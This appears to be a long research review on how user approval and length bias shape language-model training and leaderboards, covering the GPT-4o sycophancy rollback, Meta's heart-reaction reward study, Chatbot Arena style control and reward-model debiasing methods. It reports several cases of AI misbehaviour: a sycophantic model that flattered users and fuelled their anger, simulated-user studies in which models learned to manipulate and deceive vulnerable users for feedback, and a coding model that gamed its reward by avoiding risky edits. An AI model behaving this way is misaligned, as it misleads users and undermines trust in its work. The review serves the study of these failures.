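The evaluators' verdicts in this experiment were not used to train another model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which users' verdicts were used for training. OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. An update to GPT-4o, which reached all users on 25 April 2025, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

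The updated model was much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User feedback probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI does not say how much each change contributed.

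OpenAI said in a shorter account from a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI's teams investigated and reached a similar conclusion, that training had given too much weight to the conversations users liked. Their article draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

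OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly gone well, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small share of users received the new version. They liked it and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to return to it daily. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

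The A/B test was badly suited to catching this problem because its measures also included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users like flattery, it raises both the reward in training and the score in the test. A preference for long answers could escape notice in the same way.

Users complained right away. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that this version, from March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if A/B tests look good.

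The episode supports part of link 5, because users' approval became part of the reward for a new model. It does not show that earlier models had changed what users approved of, since the same thing could have happened if users' liking for flattery had never changed. OpenAI's accounts also don't mention the length of answers or include any measure of how much users trusted the answers.

The outcome also shows that users can object to a trait their ratings favour. One reason may be that a thumbs-up applies to a single answer, while many of the complaints were about the model's general behaviour. People could likewise approve of individual long answers and still dislike a model that always writes at length.

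### Heart reactions at Meta

Meta has measured the effect of user approval more directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would react to an answer with a heart emoji ("Love"). Only about one message in a thousand receives one. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. They randomly assigned users to the versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

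| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in answer length | baseline | +1% | −2% |

The 95% confidence intervals are about 1% to 19% for the smaller increase in hearts and 19% to 37% for the larger one. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one person may have sent many of them.

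The trained models became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. In one example, a model trained on hearts answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

Length hardly changed because Han and colleagues had made sure, before training the policy, that the reward model's scores had little correlation with length. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether hearts would otherwise have led to longer answers. It does show that a company can train on users' approval, and win more of it, without making answers longer.

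The researchers also read some of the messages that had received hearts. Along with encouraging messages and farewells, they found factual answers that were "perceived as correct". If users also give hearts to wrong answers they believe, their misplaced confidence affects the reward. This is close to the step from confidence to ratings in link 5. But Han and colleagues do not report how common the factual answers were or whether they were true. They also describe only one round of training, so reactions to the new models were not used to train another one.

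### Faster feedback and vulnerable users

Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses to the current version. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns these responses into rewards and updates the model. It can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

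Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because they need the code to work. This only helps with faults that someone notices. Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor discovered this through monitoring and changed the reward. A faulty edit that a user trusts would be harder to discover, because the user may keep it and the reward could then count it as a success. Cursor reports no measurements of users' trust or answer length.

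Average results can also hide effects on a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get positive feedback. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to recognize them and behaved appropriately with the others.

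A model might similarly learn to write long answers mainly for people who find length convincing, with little effect on the average length of its answers. But this experiment used simulated users, so it can't show whether interacting with a model changes what real people trust or prefer.

### Following the same people over time

To find out whether models change people's judgement in this way, researchers would have to follow the same people over successive versions of a model and measure both their confidence and their preference for length. None of these studies did so. It would also be difficult to do with existing preference data because, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out, such data don't reliably identify the raters and usually don't record what they had seen before.

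Companies that run A/B tests could collect the missing data more easily, because they already assign users to different versions at random. If one version were wordier than the other, they could wait some weeks and then run the first section's test of link 5 on those users.

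## Length-controlled scoring on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena

A bias towards long answers can influence a model even if the bias is absent from the training data. Developers usually compare several versions of a model before they release one, and if their scoring method favours long answers, they will tend to keep a wordy version. When the next model starts from that version, the effect can build up from one model to the next, much as it does over repeated rounds of training.

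Public leaderboards add to this pressure. The blogger Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that investors now use that site's scores to judge billions of dollars of investment. Developers also test unreleased models there. The company behind the site, now called Arena, had hosted more than 300 of these tests by May 2025. According to Arena's *FAQ*, users' votes can directly influence which of these models go forward.

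A score that corrects for length should weaken the pressure towards long answers. AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge, and Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, both added such a correction in 2024.

### How AlpacaEval corrects for length

Liu, Zhou and colleagues used AlpacaEval to track their model over three rounds of DPO, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. For each of the 805 prompts, the judge gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better than the baseline's, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

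AlpacaEval's creators at first left length alone, because people had shown similar biases in the data they analysed. Once developers began to compete on the leaderboard, it became clear that models could exploit the judge's biases to a degree that human biases would probably not allow. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore added the length-controlled win rate. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

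log odds that the judge prefers the model = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation) + question term

The model term is the tested model's general strength relative to the baseline. The length difference is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and the standard deviation is that of these differences across all prompts. Tanh is steep around zero and flattens towards 1 and −1, so each further increase in length counts for less. φ sets how much length matters for this model. The question term adjusts for how hard each prompt is for the baseline.

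After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for every prompt and take the average. Here is an invented example with only two prompts, in which the model term is −0.4 and φ is 1:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length difference (standard deviations) | 1 | 2 | |
| Model term | −0.4 | −0.4 | |
| Length term | 0.76 | 0.96 | |
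| Question term | 0.5 | −0.5 | |
| Log odds with the length term | 0.86 | 0.06 | |
| Win rate with the length term | 70% | 52% | 61% |
| Log odds without the length term | 0.1 | −0.9 | |
| Win rate without the length term | 52% | 29% | 41% |

The model seems better than the baseline before the correction for length and worse after it. Its second answer is longer than the baseline's by twice as much as its first, but this adds only 0.2 to the log odds that the model is preferred.

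The length correction depends on φ, which "Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" estimates separately for each model so that adding a new model doesn't change the older scores. The estimate is high if a model tends to win on the prompts where its answers are unusually long compared with the baseline's. The judge's bias could cause this pattern, but so could a model writing more when it has more to say. The method also needs the length differences to vary across prompts. If a model's answers were always far longer than the baseline's, the length term would be almost the same for every prompt, and the regression could hardly separate it from the model term.

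The correction also creates a new way to cheat. Suppose a developer cuts most of a model's answers down to a few characters and leaves intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The model loses wherever its answers are short, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected one was 25.9%. They then added a mild penalty on large values of the length coefficient φ, which hardly affected entries that had not been manipulated. It lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

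### Brief and wordy versions of the same model

Dubois and colleagues tested how easily a model could raise its score by writing more. They told six models either to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows four of the six.

| Model | Raw win rate: concise, detailed | Length-controlled win rate: concise, detailed |
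|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9%, 64.3% | 41.9%, 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 24.6% | 23.0%, 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4%, 23.2% | 21.6%, 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 24.4% | 18.2%, 30.3% |

Before the correction, an instruction to give more detail raised Claude 2.1's score from its usual 15.7% to 24.4%, well above Mixtral's usual 18.3%. The correction almost eliminated the effect of the instructions for Mixtral and cut GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41 points to 10. It had much less effect on the other two models. Claude 2.1's detailed answers still scored 12 points more than its concise ones, down from 15, although the relative difference shrank more because all its scores had risen.

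The correction may be too weak for some models. But the remaining difference could also reflect a real difference in quality, since a model trying to be brief may drop something useful even when told to keep what is necessary. The win rates can't show which explanation is right, because nobody separately checked how accurate or complete the different versions were.

On the March 2024 leaderboard, the correction mostly helped proprietary models, which tended to write shorter answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places. A version of the open model Mistral trained with DPO, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. The Mistral model's raw score was more than twice GPT-4's, but their corrected scores were almost equal.

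The models that fell furthest in rank were open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with such models having exploited AlpacaEval's length bias. But their developers may not have been aiming at the leaderboard. Training with a reward model that had a similar bias would also have produced long answers, which would then have scored well on the leaderboard.

### Agreement with human votes

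Dubois and colleagues compared the length-corrected scores with Chatbot Arena's ranking of the same 38 models. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of two rankings and equals 1 if the order is identical. The correlation was 0.94 before the correction and 0.98 after it. The p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so it could still be due to chance.

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" also tests two simpler corrections. Length normalization divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length between the model's answers and the baseline's. Length balancing calculates one win rate for prompts where the model's answer is longer and another for those where it is shorter, then averages the two.

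| Measure | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Length-normalized | Length-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Variation between concise, usual and detailed versions | 26% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Points gained by cutting answers short | 0 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 40.8 |

Length control does best on the first two measures, while length normalization is harder to cheat.

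The higher correlation suggests that the raw scores had differed from people's ranking partly because the AI judge gave length too much weight, which fits the evidence that AI judges tend to favour length more than people do. But it doesn't show that the corrected scores are free of length bias. Chatbot Arena didn't adjust for length at the time, so if its voters favoured long answers, its ranking did too. A score that matched that ranking perfectly would then share the voters' bias, and removing the influence of length entirely might lower the correlation. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its voters may pay more attention to surface features than to qualities such as factual accuracy.

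### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn people's votes between two anonymous models into scores. In August 2024, the research group that then ran the site extended this model to separate style from substance, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains:

log odds that A beats B = score of A − score of B + γ₁ × length difference + γ₂ × difference in lists + γ₃ × difference in headings + γ₄ × difference in bold text

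LMSYS divided each difference by the total for the two answers. A gap of 20 tokens is therefore 33% of the combined length of answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 2% for answers of 500 and 520 tokens. LMSYS then rescaled the differences so that their coefficients, the γs, are comparable. Unlike AlpacaEval, which has a separate φ for each model, Chatbot Arena uses the same four coefficients for every model.

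Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling gives each difference a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, then an answer that is one standard deviation longer than an equally good one wins about 56% of votes. An answer that is instead one standard deviation higher on all three kinds of formatting wins only about 52%.

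When LMSYS controlled for formatting but not length, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, and those for headings and bold text also rose. Answers with more formatting are probably longer too, so these coefficients then include some of the effect of length.

The table shows how some models' overall ranks changed.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
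| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Small models with an appealing style lost the most. On difficult prompts, GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. These moves look large partly because many models had nearly equal scores. Five models shared sixth place in the original overall ranking, so a modest change in score could drop a model several places.

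Although length had the largest coefficient, Claude 3 Opus gained more from controlling for formatting than from controlling for length. How far a model moves also depends on how much its style differs from that of its rivals, so the most influential feature overall need not matter most for a particular model.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added the number of emojis and the tone of each answer to the regression. Voters preferred a positive tone to a neutral or negative one, but length still had a coefficient of 0.238, and no other coefficient exceeded 0.043 in absolute value.

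If long answers were strengthening people's taste for length (link 5), the length coefficient should rise over time. It was slightly lower in April 2025 than in August 2024, although the two regressions included different features. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, also describes the style coefficients as fairly stable. This is mild evidence against a rapidly growing taste for length. It can't rule out a slow change, or one that affects only some people, because the voters and models on the site keep changing.

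### How Arena treats style today

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search leaderboard returned to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model by default in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. This implies that style control was already the default elsewhere.

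Arena has since extended the same method to other biases. In May 2026 it began to count votes from a new kind of comparison that starts in the middle of an ordinary chat. These votes favored the model on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier answers, and the regression now has a term for each bias. The same-company advantage could mean that people come to prefer the style they have just been reading, which would be relevant to link 5. But a model may also continue a conversation better when the earlier answers resemble its own. LMArena had noticed in 2025 that Google's Gemini models did better in longer conversations if the previous answer came from another Gemini model.

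Since July 2026, Arena has also used reward models based on millions of users' preferences to rank models, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). This could bring length bias back, because such reward models can learn from the votes to favor long answers, just as they can in RLHF. But Arena's leaderboard for AI agents also uses signs of how well the work went, such as whether users downloaded the files or had to correct the agent, so a long answer has less of an advantage there.

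Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competitor to Arena that also uses style control for length and formatting, and adjusts for how long answers take to load.

### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its open model Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's announcement, gave a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, but that score belonged to "an experimental chat version", not the model people could download.

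In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April, LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons for public review, updated its rules and promised to add the downloadable version. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimized for chat. The article also notes that the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customized models.

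Style control would have reduced the success of Meta's experimental Llama 4 entry only a little. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that the model fell from second to fifth place with style control switched on. It also fell when Chen and colleagues added controls for tone and emojis.

The downloadable version ranked far lower. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* placed the experimental version ninth, between Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using votes collected up to July 2025 and no style control. On Arena's (2026) text leaderboard of 22 November 2026, the downloadable Maverick was 260th out of 427 models, while Grok 3 was 158th and Gemini 2.5 Flash 161st. The two rankings use different votes and probably treat style differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of about 100 places.

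The episode shows that a developer may tune a model to voters' taste and submit it to a leaderboard. It is weaker evidence of pressure towards longer answers, because neither Meta nor LMArena gave length as the reason for the high score. The experimental version dropped only three places after controlling for length and formatting, so most of its advantage over the downloadable version must have come from something else, such as its tone or better answers.

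### What a corrected score can't measure

Both corrections assume that length is not useful in itself, so they may overcorrect, like the adjustment in OpenAI's summarization study. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models as if their answers were equally long is a simplification. LMSYS gives the example of a model that reasons step by step, which makes its answer longer and more likely to be right. Because LMSYS only observed how people vote, it planned randomized trials to measure the effect of length and formatting more reliably.

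A corrected score also doesn't measure whether readers' confidence is justified. If another model answers the question about the colliding carts correctly in 120 words, the same length as the wrong answer, the length term is zero and the correction changes nothing. A judge who knows little mechanics may still pick the wrong answer because it sounds more convincing. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between AI judges' preferences and more concrete measures of how well models are aligned.

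A win rate is also relative, so two models can each win half of their comparisons whether both are reliable or both make equally convincing mistakes. Neither leaderboard records how often a model's answers are correct or how strongly readers believe them, so their scores can't be used to detect misplaced confidence. Shortening a model's answers could also have side effects that might not show up in its win rate, such as a change in how certain it sounds.

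Length control changes a model's score but not its answers. Developers who use corrected rankings have less reason to choose a wordy model, but the reward used in training may still favour long answers.

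## Removing length from the reward model

Developers can also correct for length in training, which changes the answers the model gives. The simplest way is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. Its size is hard to choose, because a small penalty may leave the bias in place and a large one may discourage useful detail. Four methods published in 2024 and 2025 are more targeted. They also help test link 3, since answers should stop growing once the reward no longer favours length.

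### A length term in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, so there is no score from which to subtract a penalty. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore put the penalty into the objective behind DPO:

average reward − α × average length − β × KL(policy, starting model)

Here α is the penalty per token. By the same derivation as in ordinary DPO, the loss for each preference pair becomes

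−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected))

where σ is the logistic function and r is the implicit reward, β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model). Only the last term is new. If the chosen answer is longer, this term already explains part of the rater's choice, so the pair changes the policy less. If the chosen answer is shorter, the pair changes the policy more. With α = 0.01, a pair in which the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer starts training with a weight of 0.38, and a pair in which it is 50 tokens shorter starts with 0.62. In ordinary DPO, both start with 0.5.

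Park and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on the conversations in HH-RLHF and on OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. Although the chosen answers in both datasets were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, ordinary DPO made the model's answers about twice as long as those in the data. With the length term, the model's answers stayed close in length to the starting model's.

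At equal length, the new method's win rates were up to about 20% higher than ordinary DPO's for conversations and 15% higher for summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. But the ordinary DPO models in this comparison had a much higher KL weight, which kept their answers short by limiting every kind of change to the model. With the same KL weight, the length term made no statistically significant difference to win rates. That is still a good result, because the answers were much shorter and GPT-4 tends to favour long ones.

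The bias was also hard to see in the training data. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the preference pairs, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on new answers from the trained policies.

### A separate score for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, changed the reward model instead. ODIN has two final layers, or heads, where an ordinary reward model has one. One head scores quality and the other scores length. Training pursues three goals:

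- The sum of the two scores should predict the raters' choices.
- The quality score should have no correlation with length, and the length score as high a correlation as possible. Training therefore minimizes |corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length).
- The weights of the two heads should be at right angles, so that the heads rely on different features of the answer.

The length head can capture the part of the raters' choices that length explains. After training, the researchers discard this head and use only the quality score for reinforcement learning.

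The researchers trained ODIN on about 22,000 pairs from OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy in predicting raters' choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Policies trained with ODIN also beat policies that gave answers of similar length but were trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the researchers had tuned a length penalty for the ordinary model. Both GPT-4 and eight students preferred the answers from policies trained with ODIN.

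### Subtracting the reward that length predicts

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They assume that each reward is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias, they score a large set of answers and fit a smooth curve of reward against length, with each point based mainly on answers of similar length. They then subtract the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's reward. If 1,000-character answers average a reward of 2 and 2,000-character answers average 3, a 2,000-character answer must originally score more than one point above a 1,000-character answer to rank higher after the correction.

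On RewardBench, a test in which reward models have to pick the better of two answers, calibration raised the scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points. According to the paper's text, this figure is for a version that applies a fixed length penalty before calibration, but the chart seems to show it for calibration alone. The fixed penalty by itself raised scores by 2.18 points. Calibration cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02, while the penalty cut it to 0.21. One reason the penalty did less is that reward models use different scales, so the same penalty can be too strong for one and too weak for another.

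Huang and colleagues also used the calibrated rewards to choose preference pairs for DPO. The table shows the results with one of their two reward models. The test score is an average over eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

| Model | Measure | Before DPO | Original reward | Fixed penalty | Calibrated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Length-controlled win rate | 23.9% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
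| Llama 3 8B | Average length (characters) | 1,967 | 2,404 | 1,989 | 1,867 |
| Llama 3 8B | Test score | 62.7 | 60.5 | 61.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Length-controlled win rate | 47.0% | 62.8% | 67.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Average length (characters) | 1,521 | 2,365 | 1,491 | 1,798 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Test score | 63.7 | 58.9 | 60.5 | 60.8 |

Correcting for length improved the win rates and prevented much or all of the growth in answer length, but the fixed penalty did most of this too. DPO lowered the test scores in every case, but by less when either correction was used.

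Like length-controlled win rates, calibration assumes that long answers are no better than short ones on average, so it can overcorrect when they are better. Huang and colleagues suggest subtracting only part of the curve in such cases, but the developer has to decide how much.

### Keeping length where the question calls for it

How much length helps may depend on the question. A request to explain something as if to a five-year-old usually calls for more text than a question about what makes garlic taste hot. With this in mind, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, kept ODIN's two heads and added a third, which reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

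reward = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score

They compared this adaptive method with an ordinary reward model, ODIN and the balanced data that Singhal and colleagues had tried. All four used WebGPT's human comparisons. The last column gives the average length of answers after RLHF, compared with 198 tokens before it.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when raters chose the longer answer | Errors in the other pairs | Length after RLHF |
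|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19% | 64% | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44% | 37% | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45% | 39% | 206 |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30% | 47% | 228 |

The response lengths support link 3. RLHF added 63 tokens with the ordinary reward model but only 8 with ODIN, so removing length from the reward eliminated most of the growth.

Bu and colleagues conclude that ODIN and balanced data overcorrect, because both fail much more often on "length-sensitive" questions. But they classified a question as length-sensitive whenever raters had chosen the longer answer, regardless of the question's content. Any method that relies less on length will tend to make more errors on these questions and fewer on the rest.

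The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence. The error rates also imply that the ordinary reward model picked the longer answer in nearly three quarters of the pairs, ODIN in just under half, and the adaptive model in about 60%. Raters picked the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs in the full WebGPT dataset, so the adaptive model's rate was closest to theirs. When GPT-4o compared answers from the policies trained with these reward models, the adaptive model's answers beat the ordinary model's 37% of the time and lost 28%, while ODIN's won 28% and lost 31%.

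The adaptive method was sometimes less accurate than an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy was 0.3 to 1.7 points lower with two other base models and on pairs from Stack Exchange, although it still beat ODIN and balanced data.

All these tests, however, measure accuracy as agreement with raters. If raters choose long answers to difficult questions because they can't check the answers, the third head can learn that difficult questions need long answers. It would then preserve the bias that link 2 describes, and a method that removed this bias would score as less accurate. Distinguishing overcorrection from successful correction requires a standard of quality that doesn't come from raters.

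### Correct answers that lose for being wordy

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model write a correct and an incorrect solution to each of a set of school mathematics problems. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should score the correct solution above the incorrect one as often after the expansion as before it.

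The table shows how often five reward models did so. The last column gives the results after a correction by the researchers.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Wordy correct solution | Wordy, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
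| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |

The older model could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones when the two were about equally long, but it usually picked the correct solution when it was much longer. The four newer models had the opposite bias. The accuracy of AllenAI's model fell from 81% to 56% when the correct solution was the longer one, so it often scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Training a policy on such a reward could make it more concise but less accurate.

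Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the newer models' training data, which developers had curated to remove the preference for length. This is plausible, but the experiment compares finished models that also differ in other ways. The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes or made some solutions confusing, in which case a lower reward would be fair.

The correction suggests that wordiness itself was a large part of the problem. The researchers took the average difference between the reward models' internal activations for wordy and concise solutions as a direction that represents length. When they removed this direction from the activations, the newer models recovered much of their lost accuracy on wordy solutions, except for Skywork's Llama model, which gained only two points. Accuracy on concise solutions hardly changed.

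### Correlation across prompts and within them

The four newer models penalized wordy mathematics, but their rewards rose with length on RewardBench 2, a broader set of prompts, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. These correlations pool answers to different prompts, so they also reflect differences between prompts and don't necessarily contradict the mathematics result.

Training depends on how rewards differ between answers to the same prompt. Preference pairs compare two such answers, and adding a constant to the reward of every answer to one prompt would not change the exact solution of the RLHF objective. Rewards for different prompts therefore need not be comparable, so a correlation between length and reward that pools answers across prompts can mislead.

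Suppose a reward model scores two answers to each of two questions, and a developer calibrates the scores by subtracting the average reward at each length:

| Question | Length in words | Reward | Average reward at this length | Calibrated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 200 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| B | 200 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 300 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

After calibration, the average reward is zero at every length, so the pooled correlation is zero. But within each question, the longer answer now scores one point less than the shorter one, where it used to score one point more. The calibration overcorrected because question B has both longer answers and higher rewards, and the method treated this difference between the questions as length bias.

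The opposite can happen too. If the answers to question B had scored 0 and 1 instead, the average reward would have been 1 at every length. Calibration would have subtracted the same amount from every answer, so the longer answer to each question would still have scored higher.

Lamparth and colleagues found both patterns when they retested Huang and colleagues' method on the same five reward models. They sampled 64 answers per prompt from a small Llama model. On AlpacaEval's prompts, calibration cut the average absolute pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. The table gives the average correlation within prompts.

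| Reward model | AlpacaEval: before, after | School mathematics: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168, 0.048 | 0.297, 0.015 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061, −0.099 | 0.030, 0.146 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134, −0.065 | 0.022, 0.112 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065, −0.138 | −0.005, 0.134 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088, −0.228 | −0.024, 0.074 |

After calibration, all four newer models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval, though three of them had favoured longer ones before. On school mathematics, all four favoured longer answers more strongly than before. One likely reason is that harder problems need longer solutions, which the small model more often gets wrong. Rewards would then fall with length across problems, so calibration would give long solutions a bonus.

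These correlations are fairly weak, and most of the effects of calibration were small. When the researchers picked the answer with the highest calibrated reward from each set of 64, its length-controlled win rate against the original pick was between 48% and 51%. The win rate was significantly below 50% for two reward models and significantly above it for two. Accuracy on mathematics fell by 3.6 points with AllenAI's model and changed by less than a point with the others.

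Lamparth and colleagues didn't tune the method's settings, and the lead researchers had also developed the rival correction, which removes a length direction. That correction reduced the within-prompt correlation for all five models on AlpacaEval and improved win rates for four. These results don't contradict Huang and colleagues' success with DPO, which used other reward models, but they show that a pooled correlation near zero doesn't guarantee that a reward model treats length neutrally.

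ODIN may have a similar weakness. During training, it measures the correlation with length separately among the chosen and the rejected answers in a batch, so it mostly compares answers to different prompts. On the test pairs from OpenAssistant, ODIN matched the raters' choice 82.4% of the time when they had chosen the longer answer and 45.4% when they had chosen the shorter one. It therefore picked the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 66% for the raters, even though its pooled correlation with length was almost zero.

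### Readers' confidence

The researchers evaluated these methods by agreement with raters, the verdicts of AI judges and accuracy on standard tests. ODIN's evaluation came closest to testing readers, but its eight students chose the better answer rather than estimating how likely each answer was to be correct.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works on correcting biases in preference training and found that none measured the trained model's stated confidence. They then measured it in their own experiment with a length penalty. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, stated confidence affected readers more reliably than length did. If a correction for length also removes phrases such as "I am not sure", shorter answers could leave readers more confident than before.

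None of these papers measured readers' confidence, so they can't show whether this happens.

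## A length penalty that raised stated confidence

Lamparth and colleagues trained the same small model with and without a length penalty, then compared its accuracy and stated confidence to look for side effects. With the strongest penalty, the model's answers were 17% shorter than with no penalty. It also stated slightly higher confidence on trivia questions, although it got more of them wrong.

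### The training runs

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 3 billion parameters. The reward model was Skywork Llama 8B, one of the five that Fein and colleagues tested on wordy mathematics, and it stayed fixed throughout. Each answer received

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The researchers set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained the model four times with each value, using a different random seed each time. Answers could be at most 256 tokens long.

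They trained for 600 steps with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt, here four, and makes the above-average ones more probable.

An invented example shows what the length penalty does to such a group:

| Length in tokens | Reward without penalty | Difference from average | Reward with λ = 8 | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| 180 | 11 | −1 | −3.4 | +0.6 |
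| 220 | 13 | +1 | −4.6 | −0.6 |
| 250 | 14 | +2 | −6 | −2 |

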